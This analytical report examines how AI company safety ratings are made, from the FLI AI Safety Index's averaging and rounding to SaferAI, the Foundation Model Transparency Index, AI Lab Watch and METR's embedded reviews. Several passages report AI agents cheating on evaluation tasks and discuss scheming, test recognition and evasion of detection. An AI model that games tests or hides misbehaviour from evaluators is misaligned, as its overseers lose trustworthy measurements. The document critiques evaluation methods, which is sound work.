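Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but experiments suggest that it can backfire. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined it closely sent them suggestions. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

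The warning led guessers to discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who had received no warning. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had disclosed their interest, or may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. The advisers were anonymous students with no reputation at stake, so METR would probably behave better. But anyone who reads that METR's staff have friends at Anthropic would face the same difficulty as the guessers, because nobody knows how much to discount a finding for a friendship.

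Professionals can also struggle to decide how much weight to give a declared interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether the trials were rigorous or sloppy. In a randomised trial by John and colleagues (2019), medical journal referees who received the authors' declarations of interests with the manuscripts gave much the same ratings as referees who did not.

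Disclosure works best when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. The Future of Life Institute could tell prospective graders, before appointing them, that it will publish their grants, consultancies and discussions about jobs. Some would then give up a tie or decline to serve, but it would be too late to do either if the institute published these facts only after the grades were in.

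## How a panel's judgements become a grade

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies, reviewers gave each company letter grades, and the institute averaged the grades twice. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, but small choices in it change several of the published grades.

### The grading sheets

Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications, such as system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. They added benchmark results, press reports and answers to the institute's survey. They arranged the evidence under the 37 indicators in *grading sheets*, one for each of six domains, and sent the sheets to the reviewers on 3 June.

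The sheets condense a lot. Under the indicator on tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical weapons reduces eleven pages of a system card to a summary of five kinds of test and their methods. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are just "Not Mentioned". Reviewers can follow links to the originals, but they depend heavily on what staff chose to include. The institute says it searched for evidence on every company in the same way, and it publishes the sheets in full, so outsiders can look for omissions.

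The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, since "Not Mentioned" could describe either. It also can't verify what companies claim, so a company that exaggerates its precautions might outscore an honest rival. The sheets leave out some important practices, such as spending on security to prevent model theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Safety culture is also hard to document. The institute assesses current harms largely through benchmarks and reported incidents, which it accepts probably understate the damage.

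The sheets also explain Chinese AI regulation and list relevant provisions of European and US state rules. Reviewers may use this material as background, but it doesn't determine the grades. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute had admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores. The added context can create a different problem by making the grades partly a measure of Chinese law. According to the institute, the 2026 ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

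### Letters without fixed weights

Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise. In each one they give every company a single letter, judged against an absolute standard rather than against the other companies, and can add a short justification. The letters correspond to the points American universities use:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
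| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so two reviewers who agree on every fact can still give different grades. Suppose both would give a company an A for its legal structure, a C for publishing its whistleblowing policy, a C for the policy's quality and an F for its treatment of whistleblowers. A reviewer who weights the four equally gets 2.0, a C. One who gives half the weight to the treatment of whistleblowers and splits the rest equally gets 1.33, a D+.

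One reviewer who graded safety frameworks in July 2025 used this freedom to give extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks, reasoning that if nobody has the power to act, the quality of a company's understanding is "kind of moot". That is a sensible view, and fixed weights would have stopped the reviewer from acting on it. The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

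In the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute took one grade step off the transparency grade of any company that did not engage with its survey, and advised reviewers not to penalise the company again. A step is usually 0.3 or 0.4 points, so the penalty lowered a company's overall score by about 0.05 to 0.07 points.

### Two averages

The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Its July 2026 report gives the domain results only as letters, but its July 2025 report also includes the numbers, so the earlier report can serve as a worked example.

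| Domain, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Current harms | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.15 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Existential safety | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Governance and accountability | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Information sharing | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 15.85 | 12.57 | 10.57 |
| Overall score (total ÷ 6) | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |

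People who disagree with the institute can use these numbers to recalculate the result. Someone who thinks it unfair to grade companies on their plans for superhuman AI can drop the existential safety domain. Anthropic's score then rises to 2.97, a B-, and OpenAI's to 2.38, a C+. The domain made the grades harsher but did not change the ranking of the seven companies in that edition.

Nobody can repeat this exercise precisely for July 2026, because each letter grade covers a range of scores. Anthropic's six grades (C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+) fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

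Weighting the domains equally also gives some indicators more influence than others. Three domains have four indicators each, while information sharing has ten. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, each one in a four-indicator domain makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and each one in information sharing makes up 1/60. Publishing a whistleblowing policy would then count two and a half times as much as publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model. The institute doesn't give a reason for this difference, though there may be a good one.

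### Rounding down

The institute describes the points on its scale as "grade boundaries" but doesn't explain how it rounds a score that falls between two of them. The overall grades in all four editions match rounding down. Rounding to the nearest point instead would raise six of the nine grades in July 2026:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
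| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the institute's main findings was that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed. The companies' practices may well support that finding, but the Fs given to xAI and DeepSeek depend on the rounding rule, and without it only Mistral would have failed.

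Rounding down is reasonable, since a boundary means little if companies can fall short of it and still get the higher grade. But the institute should state the rule, especially as its report is inconsistent. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in a passage in the results.

An F also covers scores from 0 up to 0.7, about twice the range of most other grades. xAI and Mistral both got an F, although xAI's score was almost twice Mistral's.

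### OpenAI's missing 0.02 points

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, which earned it a C+. Its score later fell to 2.28, 0.02 points too low to keep that grade.

One reviewer could have made up the difference. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, and reviewers' grades count equally within a domain. If *n* reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a grade by *x* points, the overall score rises by *x* ÷ (6 × *n*). With five reviewers, one reviewer who raises one domain grade by two steps (0.6 points), for example from a C- to a C+, adds exactly 0.02 to the overall score.

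The institute doesn't disclose how many people graded each domain in July 2026. In 2024 it had at least four for every domain, but its published scores suggest that it had fewer in July 2025. Every grade on the scale has at most one decimal place, so the average of two grades is always a multiple of 0.05. In four of the six domains that year, all 24 scores above zero are multiples of 0.05, which would be very unlikely with three or more reviewers. The scores for existential safety are consistent with three reviewers. Those for information sharing all fall exactly on a letter grade, as they would if one person had set them or several had agreed.

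The institute hasn't confirmed these numbers. But if only two people graded a domain in July 2026, one of them could have restored OpenAI's C+ by raising a single grade by one step, which would have added at least 0.025 points.

The domain grades don't show a clear decline either. Compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI's grades fell in three domains, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Its risk assessment grade fell from a B to a C+, even though the institute now ranks it first in that domain. Anthropic's grade there fell by the same amount. The two companies may have tested their models less well, or the new panel may have been stricter. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain. A fall of 0.03 points is too small to show that OpenAI became less safe.

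### How an average hides disagreement

If four reviewers give a company A, A, F and F, their grades average 2.0 and the panel would publish a C. It would publish the same grade if all four gave the company a C and so agreed that it was mediocre. Reviewers who are split between excellence and failure ought to find out why they disagree.

OpenAI's F for existential safety in July 2025 may be a real case. If three reviewers produced its score of 0.67, their grades added up to 2.0 points, which is possible in only three ways:

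- C, F and F
- D+, D- and F
- D, D and F

Either one reviewer gave OpenAI a C, or two of the three gave it a passing grade. The published F shows neither.

Mistral's letter grades in July 2026 also don't show how much its reviewers disagreed. It got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. If every reviewer had given it an F in those five domains, its overall score would have been below 0.17, because a D- average is below 1.0 and counts for only a sixth. Its actual score was 0.33, so some reviewers must have given it passing grades in domains that it failed. Its averages in those five domains add up to about one point, and each must be below 0.7 to count as an F, so at least two were above zero. No grade exists between an F and a D-, so each of those averages must combine at least one F with at least one pass, which means the reviewers disagreed in at least two domains about whether Mistral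 should fail.

The institute does describe one disagreement in words. In the governance domain, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak. Reviewers will interpret it differently unless the institute gives them a rule, and one sentence would be enough.

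### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater reliability* is how closely different reviewers agree when they judge the same evidence. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because reviewers who fail most companies will often agree by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a measure in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

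Suppose two reviewers decide whether nine companies pass or fail on existential safety, and each fails six of them. They agree on five fails and two passes, which is seven of the nine companies, or 78%. By chance, they would both fail a company with probability 6/9 × 6/9 and both pass it with probability 3/9 × 3/9, which adds up to 5/9, or 56%. Kappa is therefore (7/9 − 5/9) ÷ (1 − 5/9) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

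For letter grades, a weighted version of kappa treats a split between an A and an F as much worse than one between a B and a B-. Related measures work for more than two reviewers.

The institute doesn't appear to have reported inter-rater reliability for any of its four editions. It explains how it averages the grades but not how far apart they were. It could publish one reliability figure for each domain without identifying any reviewer, provided that at least three people had graded that domain. The figures would be rough with only nine companies, but a low one would still give readers reason not to take a gap of 0.02 points seriously. Even high agreement would not prove the grades right, because reviewers with similar training can make the same mistake.

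### The argument over confidential grades

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential to encourage candour. A reviewer who expected to have to defend every grade in public might give a C to be safe. Reviewers have good reasons to want protection. Academics need companies' cooperation and may have students who want jobs at them, and OpenAI has already subpoenaed Encode, the group of reviewer Sneha Revanur, in a separate dispute. The institute describes all seven reviewers as volunteers, so they would be taking any risk without pay.

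But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from noticing an outlier. If four reviewers give a company a C and the fifth gives it an F, the average drops to 1.6, a D+. The fifth reviewer may have found something the others missed, or may dislike the company. Outsiders wouldn't know that one person had lowered the grade, so they couldn't ask why. The institute's staff could check, but they work for an organisation that campaigns against some of these companies' plans.

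The institute could limit the damage from an outlier without revealing anything by using the median, the middle grade when all are in order. In this example the median is still a C. But a lone reviewer who had noticed a serious problem would also have no effect on the grade. With only two reviewers, the median is the same as the average, so using it would not help.

Figure skating provides some evidence on whether anonymity makes judges more honest. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the sport's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, to make secret deals harder to enforce. The economist Eric Zitzewitz later found that skaters benefited slightly more from having a judge from their own country under the new system. The governing body brought the names back in 2016. The comparison is loose, because national skating federations have more influence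 over judges than AI companies have over professors. But it shows that secrecy meant to protect judges from pressure can also shield favouritism.

### Revising grades in rounds

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps judgements anonymous but makes reviewers confront their disagreements. Applied to the Index, it would have four steps:

1. Each reviewer privately grades the companies and gives reasons.
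2. The institute sends everyone the spread of grades and the reasons, without names.
3. Reviewers reconsider and grade again, keeping their original grade if the arguments haven't persuaded them.
4. The institute repeats the process until the grades stop changing much, then publishes the result and the remaining spread.

This would work well when reviewers disagree because one of them missed some evidence. A reviewer who had overlooked a company's non-disparagement agreement, for example, could learn of it from a colleague and lower the grade. It would help less with disagreements about values. Reviewers who differ on how much a remote catastrophe should count may still differ after three rounds, and the institute should then report the split instead of pressing for agreement.

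The main drawback is time, since nine companies and six domains make 54 sets of grades and the reviewers are unpaid. The institute could limit the extra work by holding a second round only where grades differed by at least a full letter. A harder problem is that people may move towards the majority because they are tired or unsure of themselves, which can make the final agreement look stronger than it is. The institute would also gain influence by deciding how to summarise the reasons it passed on, so an outside facilitator would be safer.

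### Publishing individual scores

Publishing each reviewer's grades under their name would let outsiders find outliers, test the effect of different weights and calculate inter-rater reliability.

Naming reviewers would mainly harm the reviewers themselves. Companies could complain to a reviewer's university, refuse the reviewer access or single them out in public. Some experts would decline to serve, and those most willing to be named might have the strongest views, which would make the panel less balanced. Named reviewers might also avoid grades far from those they expected their colleagues to give.

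Publishing the grades without names would reduce these risks, but not by much on a small panel whose members' specialisms are public. An easier first step would be to publish the number of reviewers for each domain, along with the highest and lowest grade for each company. Readers could then see whether the panel was split, but not who was on which side.

The institute could also publish the grades with the reviewers' names after two years, when the companies would have less reason to retaliate. It would need the reviewers' consent for past editions, since they graded on the understanding that their grades would stay confidential. If the four who have served since 2024 agreed, readers could soon compare how the same people graded the same companies over time.

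## Ratings built on published criteria and tests

When a rating comes from an expert panel, readers have to trust the experts. A rater can instead publish its criteria, its evidence and the reason for each score, so that readers who doubt a score can redo it. The rater's reputation then matters less, because outsiders can find its mistakes. Some raters also test the AI models.

### Recalculating a SaferAI score

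*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI rates companies. The researchers scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

The criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention it and 100% if it is exemplary, with fixed steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

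The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scoring sheet with SaferAI's numbered criteria, shows the arithmetic for xAI in July 2025:

1. Three criteria, each worth a third, ask whether the company states the most risk it will accept in words, partly in numbers and fully in numbers. xAI scored 90%, 75% and 50%, an average of about 71%.
2. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The process for choosing the tolerance makes up the other 20%, and there xAI got nothing. The result is 0.8 × 71 = 57%.
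3. Setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% of its dimension, which counts for a quarter of the overall score. It therefore added 57 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 5 points, to xAI's total.

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can trace a panel grade in this way.

One SaferAI researcher drafted the scores for three dimensions, and another drafted those for governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The review probably caught errors, but the reviewers were checking existing scores and may have been reluctant to change them. The process also didn't measure how often independent scorers would agree. As published, it has no stage for companies to contest their scores.

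Anthropic came first in SaferAI's ratings with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it discloses in a footnote. Readers can check the reasons for G42's scores, but someone outside SaferAI should have scored that company.

The narrow gaps deserve little weight. An average criterion counts for 1/65 of the total, so raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to its total. Three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, or Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

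These scores date from the December 2025 paper. SaferAI most recently updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Letting companies answer

A *foundation model* is a general-purpose AI model on which companies build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a company's leading model, the model itself, and how people use it. The Index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points for publishing bad news.

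Two members of the team scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The average score at that stage was about 31, so two scorers who each awarded 31% of points at random would agree 0.31² + 0.69² = 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly (0.894 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) = 0.75. This is good agreement, though colleagues who designed the indicators together should agree more easily than strangers would.

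The companies then had a week to respond initially, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. Their scores rose by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Most of the changes came from companies clarifying, correcting or adding to what they disclosed, so the Index prompted some of the disclosure it measured. But a company with no staff to spare for the exercise may score lower than an equally open rival.

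Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the team searched public sources with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found more than the people did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, and Anthropic was one of the six companies. The team reviewed everything the agent found, which limits the risk of favouritism, but a second search with a rival's model would have been a useful check.

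IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency has deteriorated, but the two figures are not directly comparable:

- Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter.
- The share of invited companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

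Individual cases are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Weights chosen by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in 2024, and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded and "just me". He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. He uses public information to judge what companies are doing to prevent extreme risks from AI. He chooses the criteria and sets the scores and weights, which he calls "largely judgment calls". He invited anyone, including companies, to tell him what was wrong or missing.

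AI Lab Watch (2025) published the following scores in July 2025. The last row shows what happens if all seven categories count equally.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
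| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Published overall score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **26%** | **20%** | **15%** |

Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman gives preventing it more than a fifth of the total weight. Many people would dispute that choice, but weighting all the criteria equally barely changes the result. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, the other four companies, each scored 5% or less under his weights.

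The scores are harder to defend. Stein-Perlman (2025) said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". When one reader asked why the site had so many of them, he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, which is a fair question for any rater that uses percentages.

The scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Every model that the companies now sell as their best came out after that date.

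### Testing the models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) has scores that are easier to interpret. It includes the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on its task, across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

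The two Google results show that a company grade can hide differences between models. Google DeepMind's C in the AI Safety Index would be of little help to a customer choosing between those two. Results also depend on which hazard is tested. Whitehead reported that models with openly released weights did worst on the tracker, but the highest cheating rate in the table belongs to a Google model whose weights are not public.

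FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, covered only four models. An attacker could misuse two of them for under $300, and one of those two came from Google. Google therefore looks weaker on this test than in the scorecards that judge documents. One result settles little, though, because a model that is expensive to misuse may still cheat on its own initiative.

Readers of such results have to trust that the scenarios resemble real use, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Publishing every scenario would make the results easier to repeat but would also let developers train their models to pass. An independent rerun with fresh scenarios would avoid that problem and the doubts raised by Gray Swan's tie to OpenAI. Gray Swan also sells testing to frontier AI labs, according to its *Research-First AI Security*.

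### How closely the raters agree

If different methods rank companies in the same order, the order probably doesn't depend on one rater's quirks. The table ranks the five companies that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rate, once by SaferAI's December 2025 scores and once by the institute's July 2026 scores.

| Company | Institute's score | Institute's rank | SaferAI's score | SaferAI's rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
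|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the differences into one number. It is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With n companies, the formula is:

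ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those match SaferAI's order at least this closely, so a random ranking would do so about 4% of the time.

The correlation can change a lot when just two companies swap places. In the institute's December 2025 edition, which is closer in time to SaferAI's scores, xAI ranked above Meta. Using that edition gives a correlation of 0.7, and random rankings would produce one at least that high about 12% of the time.

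The two ratings also share material, so any agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between independent ratings would be. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its chapter on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's tracking of companies' safety research in its chapter on existential safety.

Removing both chapters changes neither the order of the companies nor the correlation of 0.9. The letter grades in the institute's other four chapters average 2.8 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI, 2.2 for Google DeepMind, 1.2 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI. However, each letter covers a range of scores, so Google DeepMind's actual score in those chapters might be higher than OpenAI's, which would lower the correlation to 0.7. The borrowed material doesn't seem to explain most of the agreement.

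A more worrying explanation is that all these raters reward disclosure. AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index put the five companies in the same order (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI), although AI Lab Watch is about preventing catastrophe and the index is about openness, even on matters such as water use. Open companies may also be more careful, but raters who depend on published documents would produce similar rankings even if they weren't.

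### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The economists divided the disagreement into three parts:

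| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters measure the same thing with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Raters include different things | 38% |
| Weights | Raters disagree about how much each thing matters | 6% |

The AI raters' correlations look better, but they come from only five companies, with an obvious leader and laggard, while the ESG study covered hundreds of firms.

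The AI raters differ in scope. SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks, whereas the institute also considers military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues use this difference to explain why they rank Meta above Google DeepMind when other raters do the opposite. Meta commits more explicitly in its framework to modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

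Scope can't be the whole explanation. In its chapter on safety frameworks alone, the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel may have weighted the same kind of evidence differently, or read it differently, which would be a disagreement over measurement. But both companies also published new frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's paper, so the documents had changed too.

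In their measurements, the raters disagree most clearly about how good the best framework is. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, judging it against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-. A rank correlation doesn't capture this difference, but a regulator may care more about it than about which company came first.

Weights matter mainly when companies are close. Equal weights left AI Lab Watch's top three in the same order. In SaferAI's ratings, dropping the governance dimension would put OpenAI first, with 33% to Anthropic's 29%. Measuring the three effects properly would require each rater's score on every indicator, but the institute doesn't publish these scores.

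Berg and his colleagues also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company influenced the company's scores on particular topics. People who rate AI companies could easily do the same. Someone who thinks Anthropic is careful may read a vague sentence in its framework generously, then read a similar sentence from xAI as an evasion. SaferAI could test for this by removing company names from a sample of passages and asking new scorers to grade them.

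### What a rubric can't do

Raters using a rubric can score only what a company has written down. In July 2025, xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, the highest of the five companies on the scoring sheet, and Meta was next at 24%. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave xAI an F for risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and the final version omitted those thresholds.

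SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could therefore earn points for a danger threshold set too high to be useful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) criticised Meta for setting its trigger for taking precautions too high.

Companies can also write their frameworks to score well on the rubric. SaferAI calculates that a framework combining the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Much better frameworks are therefore possible, but a company could reach the same score by copying its rivals' provisions without following them. A company with strong internal controls but a short framework would score badly.

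Rubric-based ratings also go out of date quickly. The newest Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, assessed models that were current that May, such as OpenAI's o3. SaferAI's paper assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. The 34% score therefore includes credit for a stronger pledge to pause development than Anthropic now makes.

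Updating the criteria keeps a rating relevant but makes its scores harder to compare over time. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but even small changes in wording can matter. On the July 2025 scoring sheet, one criterion required a stated risk tolerance for "most" risks. By December, the criterion with the same number required one for "all" risks, and no company reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance. xAI fell from 57% to below 25%, which could be due to the stricter wording, the final framework it had published in between, or both. Its score for identifying risks rose from 5% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) to 22% in the December paper.

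Rubrics still depend on expert judgement, mostly in the choice of criteria. SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a paper whose lead author is its founder, Siméon Campos. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had its indicators reviewed by outside researchers and an advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The board members don't decide any company's score, but their reputations give the Index some of its authority.

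Applying the criteria takes judgement too. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether companies justify leaving out certain risks. Cohere explained that it excluded the risk of AI acting autonomously because research on it was still immature, and got no more than 10%. Experts would disagree about whether that is a good reason. Because SaferAI publishes the passage, the score and the weight, a reader who sides with Cohere can change the score and recalculate the total.

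## Inside access and the right to publish

An *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, can examine internal test results, question staff and see whether the company follows its own rules. In exchange, the company gets some control over what the assessor publishes.

Anthropic says it keeps that control because some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators and relies on them to give the public their evidence and conclusions about risk.

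Contracts can give a company a veto over a report, a right to redact confidential material, or a right to delay publication. The veto is the worst of these for readers, who may never learn that a blocked report existed.

The company takes a risk too, since an assessor that knows several rivals' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company but prevents most of METR's staff from checking the work. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

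### Reports that companies had to approve

For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, nothing the companies held back was important to its conclusions.

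METR also admitted that its working relationships with the companies had shaped some of its judgement calls. If Google asked METR to delete a sentence, METR could report the deletion, but a redaction notice wouldn't cover a sentence that METR left out because it wanted Google to take part again next year. Readers can correct for this kind of influence only if they know which judgements it affected.

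A month later, METR published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Lawyers are an obvious choice to check for trade secrets, but the communications team's involvement is harder to justify because that team is responsible for the company's image.

According to METR, both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

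An informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding is very damaging. METR's wasn't, since it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. But OpenAI did approve some unflattering details for publication. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the cheating made the main measurement unreliable. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting the cheating as success would have raised that figure to more than 270 hours.

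The same evaluation shows why METR wants more access. OpenAI's staff had found the model misbehaving and told METR about it, which METR found reassuring. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

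### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks from its models. METR reads a fuller version and publishes a review. Readers therefore have to keep track of both what Anthropic cuts from its own report and what it cuts from METR's review.

Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions to compare for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions (METR, 2026).

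In May 2026, METR (2026) published a more critical review. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. After Anthropic planned changes, METR wrote an updated review that took them into account and published both versions. This is good practice because readers can see what METR thought before the company responded.

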